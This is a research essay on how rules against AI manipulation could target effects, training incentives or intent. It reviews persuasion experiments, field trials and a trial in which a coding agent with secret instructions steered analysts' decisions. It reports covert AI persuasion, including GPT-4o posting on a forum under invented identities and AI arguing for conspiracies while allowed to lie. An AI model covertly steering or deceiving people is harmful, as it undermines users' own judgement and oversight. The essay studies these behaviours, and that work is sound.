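# Which anti-manipulation target remains workable for superhumanly persuasive AI

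## Three things an anti-manipulation rule can target

AI manipulation is influence by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning. Concerns about it include sales pitches and political messages, but Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned in *Artificial Influence* that widespread, highly persuasive AI could also contribute to humans losing control of their own future. A rule or safeguard against manipulation can test how a system changes people's beliefs, decisions or welfare (an effect target), whether its training or objective rewards influencing people (an incentive target), or whether it acts in order to influence them (an intent target).

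Suppose a company that sells photo-editing software has a chatbot on its website. An amateur photographer arrives looking for the basic plan at £8 a month. The chatbot praises her pictures, lists features she will probably never use and tells her, truthfully, that a discount ends at midnight. Within twenty minutes she has bought the professional plan at £45 a month.

Under an effect target, an investigator would have to show that the chatbot changed what the buyer bought, and perhaps that the change was for the worse. The invoice isn't enough to establish either, so the investigator needs to know what she would have bought from a plain price list, and may also want to know whether she would stand by the purchase after having the facts for a week. How the company built the chatbot does not matter.

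Under an incentive target, the evidence comes from the company's training records, and the photographer herself hardly matters. The records would show whether the company rewarded the chatbot for upgrades, or for something that tends to accompany them, such as long conversations. If it did, the chatbot fails even if the photographer wanted the professional plan all along. If the company only trained the chatbot to imitate transcripts of its best sales staff, it didn't reward the chatbot for influencing customers, so the chatbot may pass even if it delivers the same pitch word for word.

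Whether the chatbot broke a rule that targets intent depends on why it mentioned the midnight deadline. The photographer may have asked about prices, or the chatbot's computation may have treated the deadline as a means of getting the sale. An investigator could check whether the chatbot leaves out the deadline when talking to customers who aren't influenced by deadlines, or could look for the plan in its written reasoning or internal activity. The chatbot could break the rule even if its pitch didn't lead to a sale.

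So the same transcript can pass or fail depending on facts that aren't in it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a reproach about a broken promise, which may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which influences people by giving them reasons and evidence they can assess. There is little agreement beyond that contrast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, gives a common usage on which manipulation means influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers dispute how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind,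 defines manipulation by whether the influence deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, rather than by whether it is hidden.

Ordinary cases explain why the definition of manipulation is still disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reports that most theories treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can change behaviour without adding information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, even though the target can see what is going on. A teacher might manipulate a student into a course that opens up the student's career. According to the entry, there is still something compelling in the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason, but the literature agrees on little beyond that. Whether manipulation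 also requires harm, hiddenness or intent remains open.

### The four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to recognise manipulation by an AI system whose designers did not intend it. It describes the space of possible definitions with four axes.

- An incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss (the error score), that the system receives in training.
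- A system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.
- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm, on the account they cite, occurs when the person would have been better off overall had the system not acted.

Incentives and intent carry over directly as targets. The effect target is wider than harm, because an evaluator can measure a change in belief without judging whether it was bad. Either way, the evaluator needs a baseline to compare with the person's beliefs or choices after contact with an AI. The simplest baseline is the person's state beforehand. Carroll and colleagues object that people change anyway, often for the better. Someone who follows the news, for example, should end up with different beliefs. A more defensible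 baseline is the natural shift, which is how the person would have changed without the system. But that depends on what the person would have done instead. The photographer might have used the price list, phoned a salesperson or asked a rival's chatbot, and each alternative gives a different measured effect for the same purchase.

Covertness is the only axis without a corresponding target. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, since influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, disagrees because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be harmed by it. Klenk points to subscriptions that are easy to start and exhausting to cancel, whose victims usually see the obstruction, and adds the practical objection that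 if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposure cures it, and the people being manipulated become responsible for fighting it. These objections seem right. A notice that the chatbot exists to sell upgrades would make it less covert but might leave the midnight deadline just as effective. Covertness can make a finding of manipulation more serious under any of the three targets, but it is a poor basis for the finding itself.

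Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to behave manipulatively. A system may never act on the incentive because its data are too limited, the model is too weak, or training settles on another strategy that scores well enough. To show that a system can manipulate without an incentive, they give the example of an untrained, randomly initialised system that does so by an extremely improbable accident. Imitation, which they also discuss, is more relevant to regulators. Language models learn from text in which people manipulate one another, and can reproduce that behaviour without being rewarded for influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. An incentive is therefore a good reason to inspect a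 system, but only weak evidence that it has manipulated anyone.

### Who favours which target

Tarsney makes the most direct case for judging effects. He argues that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and that a system that can talk consumers into harmful purchases is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. He counts a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant publicly available information and adequate time to think. The standard is the person's own informed judgement, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them. For the photographer, an evaluator would compare what she would have bought unprompted, what she bought after the chat, and what she would endorse buying after seeing rival products and a record of the features she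 uses. Tarsney concedes that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of working hours, and proposes having other AI systems do much of the assessment.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) starts from the agent's objective instead. Under its definition, a language agent manipulates a person when the person's response benefits the agent and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. Benefit is measured by the agent's objective function, the quantity that training increases or decreases, which developers can often access. The benefit condition distinguishes systematic manipulation from error, and evaluators don't need a theory of machine intention to apply it.

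Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add an engineering argument. They consider it hopeless to specify which preferences a user ought to have, so they prefer to remove a system's incentive to control those preferences rather than reward it for producing the right ones. They acknowledge that a system without this incentive may still shift people's preferences as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only where preferences withstand influence that the system has no incentive to exert. It also needs an estimate of how the person would have developed by default, so targeting incentives does not avoid the baseline problem.

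Targeting intent fits ordinary moral judgement. Several of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include intent in their definition of manipulation. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues offer a narrower argument, about accidents. If a system does something covert, harmful and rewarded only once, while trying out actions at random, a definition without intent would count that as manipulation. Adding intent picks out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Intent and incentives are still closely related, however. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal notion of intention as conceptually similar to its own incentive measure. Much of the work on incentives builds on that paper's causal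 influence diagrams, which are graphs linking a system's decisions to its reward.

Klenk argues that an intent test can miss manipulation. Suppose a company lets software test many page designs and install whichever sells best. The winning design may be clearly manipulative even though nobody meant to trick anyone. Klenk proposes a test of indifference instead, under which influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and its means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. The midnight deadline meets this test if it is in the pitch because it sells. To prove that, an investigator must examine either the training that selected the line or the computation that produced it, so indifference refines the incentive and intent targets more than it replaces them. Courts can avoid this difficulty by imputing intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how an AI's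 intention might be imputed from its designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect. If courts impute intention from foreseeable effects, however, the intent rule becomes an effect rule in practice.

### The scaling argument

All three targets seem workable for a mediocre chatbot, but they may not be for a superhumanly persuasive AI, one that can change beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has already demonstrated this ability in text conversations against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The argument is that each target depends on something that fails as persuasive ability grows.

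People who consult superhumanly persuasive AI every day have no uninfluenced state that effect measures can use as a baseline. An AI persuasive enough to sell the £45 plan may also be able to shape what the buyer endorses a week later.

Incentive analysis ends up requiring a better understanding of training than evaluators have. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, since its reward usually depends in some way on what people do, and that training over long horizons creates more opportunities for influence. If applied strictly enough, a test for such incentives would fail nearly every system that learns from people, including a mathematics tutor whose purpose is to change what students believe. Separating the harmful incentives from the harmless ones then requires detailed knowledge of the data, the reward and the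 training procedure.

Attributing intent to an AI system requires interpretability, the set of methods for reading a model's internal computation, and those methods may not keep up with advances in AI. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that a system uses concepts unlike human ones, in which case people might not recognise when it is planning to influence someone.

This claim needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Tarsney argues that it is easier to lead people towards what they would endorse on reflection than away from it, because misleading them means working against their natural tendencies and keeping a false story consistent. If so, a weaker but honest AI adviser could preserve a usable baseline against a stronger persuader, though Tarsney grants that a hostile system might need to succeed only once or twice. Persuasive ability also affects some targets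 more than others. It directly threatens the baseline, but it does not by itself make training records harder to read. Outsiders' access to those records depends mostly on the developer.

Even if the targets fail in different cases, combining them creates other problems. Klenk warns that a definition that requires only one of several criteria risks inheriting the false positives of each, and that a remedy for one kind of manipulation, such as a disclaimer against hidden influence, may do nothing about another. A rule that requires every criterion can miss manipulation, because a developer can escape it by avoiding whichever criterion is easiest to avoid.

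### What "workable" means

A target can be philosophically accurate but useless in practice. Klenk separates whether a definition captures all and only the cases of manipulation from whether it works in design and policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right, as long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. By this practical standard, a workable criterion meets four conditions.

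1. People can state it precisely enough that two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Carroll and colleagues found existing notions of AI manipulation either too vague to implement or hard to carry from one domain to another.
2. Evaluators can measure it before anyone suffers harm. For the chatbot, that means before release, and not after a year of complaints about subscriptions.
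3. Someone other than the developer can enforce it, which requires access to the evidence. Companies have little reason to open their systems to researchers whose findings might embarrass them.
4. It still holds when a developer optimises a capable system against it.

The fourth condition is the hardest, and superhuman persuasion matters most there. Any score is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people optimise for it. Suppose an anti-manipulation law requires the software company to show that buyers still endorse their purchase a week later, and the company trains its chatbot on that survey. The chatbot can improve its score by recommending the £8 plan to people who need nothing more, or by leaving people more firmly convinced that they needed the £45 one, and the survey results would not show which it had done.

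## What effect scores show when AI out-persuades expert humans

The cleanest way to measure an AI's effect on people is a short experiment in which researchers decide who talks to the persuader and who talks about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, released the results in June and revised them in November. They preregistered each one, filing the design and planned analysis before collecting data. The results cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Human experts matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. An effect target can still rely on a sound control group, but it no longer has the human standard that a regulator might have used to judge the size of an effect.

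### The four experiments

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The researchers used six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They instructed the models to persuade by supplying information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

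The human persuaders had several advantages. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which stances to argue. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

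| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

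Adding the last two columns of any row gives the AI's own shift, which is about 13 or 14 points.

For their second attempt, the coached debaters had a tool that showed them how the researchers had prompted the AI, how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

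In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who spoke to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and people who spoke to the AI gave 21.3p more.

The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, about five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations that participants re-rated, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

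### What the control conversation still measures

The control group's change estimates how much ratings would shift over a quarter of an hour without persuasion. People's ratings vary when they answer the same question twice, and a pleasant chat may make them more agreeable. Both things happen in the control group too, so subtracting its change leaves the effect of the persuasion. This works however strong the persuader is, even if a future model moved people by 40 points. Superhuman persuasion therefore doesn't destroy the baseline in a single randomised conversation. It is more plausible that it would do so over months, when people in the comparison group are likely to be consulting AI as well.

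The human persuaders could also serve as a yardstick. Suppose a regulator allowed campaign chatbots to move voters no further than a trained canvasser does, because society already accepts canvassing. The canvassers in this study moved people 6.9 points and the AI moved them about 13, so the chatbot would exceed the limit even if everything it wrote were true and relevant. The campaign could comply only by making the chatbot worse at explaining things. If the regulator raised the limit to 13 points, it would no longer correspond to any influence that people are used to.

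Comparing an AI with human persuaders can still help to estimate what the AI displaces. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the benefit or harm of AI persuasion depends on what people would otherwise have encountered, since much existing advocacy is itself selective or misleading. Based on their donation experiment, a charity would raise an extra 14.7p per person if it replaced its canvassers with the AI, and an extra 21.3p per person if it used the AI on people whom no canvasser would have reached. Both figures are correct, so a rule that limits effects has to specify which comparison it uses.

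Neither comparison separates informing from misleading. A voter who moves 13 points after reading about a cost overrun gets the same score whether the overrun was real or invented. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix rational and manipulative strategies, so a single score probably reflects both.

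Even a very high score may involve no manipulation. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A model that was superhumanly good at finding such actions would out-persuade every human without manipulating anyone. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become.

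The size of a persuasive effect reveals little about its direction, as a study of conspiracy theories shows. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth, although debunking produced more of the large individual changes.

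### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in their second experiment. Prompts alone did not keep the models to the right length, so the researchers recalculated the target for each day *t*:

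ℓₜ = (E − pₜMₜ) / (1 − pₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the new target, E is the debaters' mean message length, Mₜ is the model's mean so far and pₜ is the share of the sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 42. Over the whole experiment, the models averaged 55 words.

The limits cut the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, which erased its advantage over the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the analysis allowed for the number of claims, it made no detectable difference whether the persuader was an AI.

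This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show that the number of claims is the cause. The limits changed length, delay and the number of claims together, and the 89% figure comes from comparing 13 averages. The study also doesn't establish why volume works. Each extra claim might persuade readers a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. Or readers might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the claims.

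Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for a definition of manipulation. Under the first two, readers are responding to reasons, provided that the claims are true. Under the third, they are swayed by the amount of text instead of reasoning about what it says, which is much closer to having their reasoning bypassed. An evaluator could test this by padding some of the AI's messages with true but irrelevant claims. If the padding moved people as much as relevant evidence did, that would strongly support the third explanation.

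The result also suggests capping message length and speed as a safeguard. Such a cap is easy to state, and an outsider could check compliance without seeing the model's training or internals. But the capped AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points. Because the cap applies to each message, a model could spread its 37 claims over several days. A cap would also give developers a reason to look for the claims that persuade most per word, whatever their merit. I expect such a cap to help with current models but to become less effective as models improve.

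### What users notice

The study gives strong reasons not to rely on asking users about harmful effects, although that is the cheapest way to find them. An automated system extracted the factual claims from the persuaders' messages and checked them by web search. The share of inaccurate claims hardly correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, or 0.25% shared variation). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

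Suppose an auditor reads a chatbot's transcripts only when a user complains of dishonesty. If users' suspicion is almost unrelated to whether the chatbot's claims are false, the auditor will find about as many false claims as by picking transcripts at random. Looking for transcripts with low satisfaction scores could work even less well than random selection. Costello and colleagues found that participants whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI afterwards, than participants whose AI debunked one.

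Users are also bad at identifying which persuasive techniques an AI has used on them. In the donation experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, including escalating commitment and anticipated regret. The AI may have strayed from its instructions, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

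User reports are more useful when events later expose the falsehood. The amateur photographer will discover that her £45 plan lacks a promised feature when she tries to use it, but a voter who has read a false statistic about immigration may never find out. Users can also report what they know directly, such as whether a chatbot kept pestering them after they declined. But an audit of factual accuracy needs someone to check the claims.

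Developers can't assume that models will stay accurate as they become more persuasive. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, according to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4o's statements were accurate 62% of the time when its prompt called for a lot of information and 78% with other prompts. The information-heavy approach was also among the most persuasive, so a developer who chose prompts by effect score alone would have increased false statements along with persuasion.

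### The dispute over real-world reach

Several writers accept the laboratory results but doubt that they carry over to elections and other public contests. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

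Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have signed up to pay attention. His best evidence comes from a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. A campaign that texted a million people would therefore get between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. Even if each one moved a voter by the full 12.9 points, the average effect across everyone targeted would be 0.02 to 0.04 points.

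Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But advertisements are not conversations, and polls can miss for many reasons. He also points to foreign influence operations that attracted almost no real audience, but the report he cites, the first in a series OpenAI began in 2024, predates the models that beat the debaters. Low response rates may also matter less if contact is cheap. CBS News (2026), in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reported that AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

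*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, which Linch (2026) wrote for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups believe. On that definition, Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch also thinks the donation result is overstated, since participants were giving away fractions of a pound.

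The same article gives a reason to think laboratory scores are too low. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit debating forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o covertly on the forum itself, where it reached about the 98th percentile in changing users' minds. It posted under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Ethical experiments can't use that kind of lie, so their effect scores may understate what a less scrupulous operator could achieve.

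People's beliefs about their partner also complicate the comparison. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants who their partner was, so the scores in their study may not match those of a product that people know is a chatbot.

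The most direct field evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

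That conclusion is convincing for a chatbot that waits for one policy to come up, but it doesn't tell us what happens when a system can raise the subject itself or reach a person through other people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that a powerful AI could target someone's allies, constituents and social media feed at the same time, and that avoiding AI might not be possible. Kalla's comparison group also used a chatbot for the eight weeks, so the experiment measured only the effect of the modification and couldn't detect any influence the ordinary chatbot had on both groups.

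Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' case. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Experienced salespeople or politicians might have done better than the debaters, and so might a friend or doctor the participant already trusted. The measure a regulator should use depends on the product. Effect per person targeted suits a campaign that sends unsolicited texts. Effect per conversation suits the software company's sales chatbot, because the photographer has already come to it with a question.

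### Measurements that would make effect targets tractable

The most valuable addition would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to the same model with or without an instruction to make only accurate claims. True and false claims are equally associated with persuasion, but that is only a correlation. The difference between the two groups would estimate how much of the effect depends on falsehood. Costello and colleagues did something close to this and found that the instruction greatly reduced the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories. They also found that later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. An evaluator could therefore give participants a fact-checked transcript and count only the shift that remains afterward, as a simple approximation to Tarsney's standard of what people would endorse when well informed.

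Neither method catches a misleading selection of true facts, and the midnight discount in the photographer's chat was real. Disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 UK policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling participants about the chatbot's intent reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while only labeling it as AI did little. An evaluator could report how much of a system's effect disappears after this disclosure. A warning can also make people distrust good arguments, so the lost portion isn't necessarily manipulation, but a large loss would justify a closer look at the transcripts.

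A limit on persuasive effect needs to specify when the effect is measured. A limit of 5 points would have ruled out every AI persuader in the pooled results if applied to the immediate effect, but none of them if applied to the effect months later. The later figure is more relevant to political beliefs that people have time to reconsider. The immediate figure matters more for a donation or a purchase, because the money is gone by the time the effect fades.

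Repeated exposure is harder to measure because the effects may be small and the comparison group keeps using AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two equal groups, where d is the effect in standard deviations and earlier attitudes are not adjusted for. That is about 120 people per group for Kalla's open conversation and about 13,600 for eight weeks of stealth influence. Adjusting for earlier attitudes reduces these numbers, but routine testing of slow influence would still need the cooperation of companies with many users. Assigning people to different numbers of conversations would show whether effects accumulate, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question.

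Evaluators would also have to fix the test audience in advance. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to a stance and 3.7 points among those who were already sympathetic, so a developer could select participants who would produce a favorable result. Independent checkers would also need transcripts, which are hazardous to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study, released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model.

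## Analysts steered by honest AI advice: measuring influence without a right answer

Fact-checking won't catch an AI adviser that steers people between two options when a competent person could defend either. Professional work is full of such choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time, although a coin flip had determined which option that was. The result suggests that the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), is wrong to hold that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

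### The trial

The 50 analysts all practised causal inference, which means estimating what an intervention caused. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on synthetic data about a fictional farming cooperative that sold its members an advice service. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. To be worth keeping, the service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board did not say how to measure productivity. Each of the analysts' four main choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross that threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

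For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, called its lean. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice and defend it with the strongest case the data could support. The instructions also forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The table takes the options from *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) and the agreement rates for each decision from 新智元.

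| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's lean | Implied gap between arms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80 |
| Comparison method | Change since joining (difference-in-differences), or adjusted levels | 82% | 64 |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 |

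The last column takes a short calculation. Call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent leans towards A, and *b* the share who choose A when it leans towards B. The pull of the lean is *a* − *b*. If half the analysts get each lean, the agreement rate is

½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

so the pull is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 86% therefore means a gap of 72 points between the two arms, which is the figure Herdagdelen and colleagues report (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

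The pull, 72%, is a better number to quote than the 86% agreement rate, because some analysts would have agreed with the agent by chance. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's lean determined 72% of the choices. Analysts made the other 28% on their own, and the coin matched half of those by chance, which adds 14 points and brings agreement to 86%.

### Why a coin flip supplies a baseline

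Research on overreliance usually needs a correct answer, because it counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. The coin flip makes it possible to measure influence without knowing which answer is correct, or even what the analysts would have chosen by themselves. Suppose 80% of analysts would measure yield per hectare whatever the agent recommended. Then 80% of those whose agent favours that measure agree with their agent, and so do 20% of those whose agent favours the alternative. Average agreement is 50% and the gap is zero, as it should be for an agent with no influence.

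The method also doesn't need people whom AI has never influenced. Both groups may have used Claude every day for years, but a coin flip decides who goes in which group, so their habits are the same on average. This answers part of the argument that superhumanly persuasive AI would leave effect targets without a baseline. Even if everyone had an adviser, an evaluator could still compare people whose advisers lean one way with people whose advisers lean the other.

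Analysts who used no AI would have made a much worse comparison group, because comparing them with users would combine the agent's technical help with the effect of its lean. Both arms of the coin flip got the same help, so comparing those arms isolates the effect of the lean. Eleven of the 61 people recruited worked without AI, by choice according to 新智元. Reviewers who did not know who had used AI found serious errors in six of their analyses and in three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Eleven people who choose to avoid AI may differ from the rest in many ways, so these figures can't show how much the agent improved the work.

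The method also works for products. A regulator could have the photo-editing company's chatbot favour the £8 plan for a random half of its customers and the £45 plan for the rest, then compare what they buy. This requires control over the chatbot's instructions but no access to its training data or internals, so an outside tester could do it.

### The recommendation and the steps before it

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When it leaned towards extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it leaned against. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points (*p* = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, which misses the conventional 5% cut-off. Analysts also seemed 23 points more likely to contradict their own estimate when the agent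 leaned that way, but the evidence for this was weaker still (*p* = 0.110).

Once the analysts had an estimate, the board's threshold left them little to decide, though an auditor who tested only the final recommendation might conclude that they had kept control of it. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So the agent could largely settle the conclusion through choices about measurement and weighting, without arguing for it. An effect test for an AI agent should therefore randomise the intermediate steps as well as the final advice.

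Having a view beforehand gave analysts only modest protection from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it, replying "Okay, let use you recommendation".

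Analysts who spoke first kept their original side 94% of the time when the agent supported it and 40% of the time when the agent opposed it. The pull was therefore about 54 percentage points (53 in the researchers' own estimate), compared with 72 overall. These analysts may have been unusually confident, and there were only 38 cases, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the safety gain from asking for the user's opinion first. Asking first would probably weaken the pull but leave most of it in place.

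### The analysts' own accounts

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

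The questionnaire doesn't quite establish the headlines' claim that the analysts were steered without noticing. The analysts had to give their reasons, and people who have accepted an argument normally give it without saying where it came from. They may have known that the agent had suggested the idea.

For oversight, though, the analysts' awareness matters less than what a reader could learn from their reports. A manager who read the written justifications would find the agent mentioned by about one analyst in seven. Confidence ratings would not help either, since analysts who followed every lean averaged 71 out of 100 and those who departed from at least one averaged 73. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article, notes that organisations treat a signed recommendation as proof of independent judgement, and that this proof is becoming less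 reliable.

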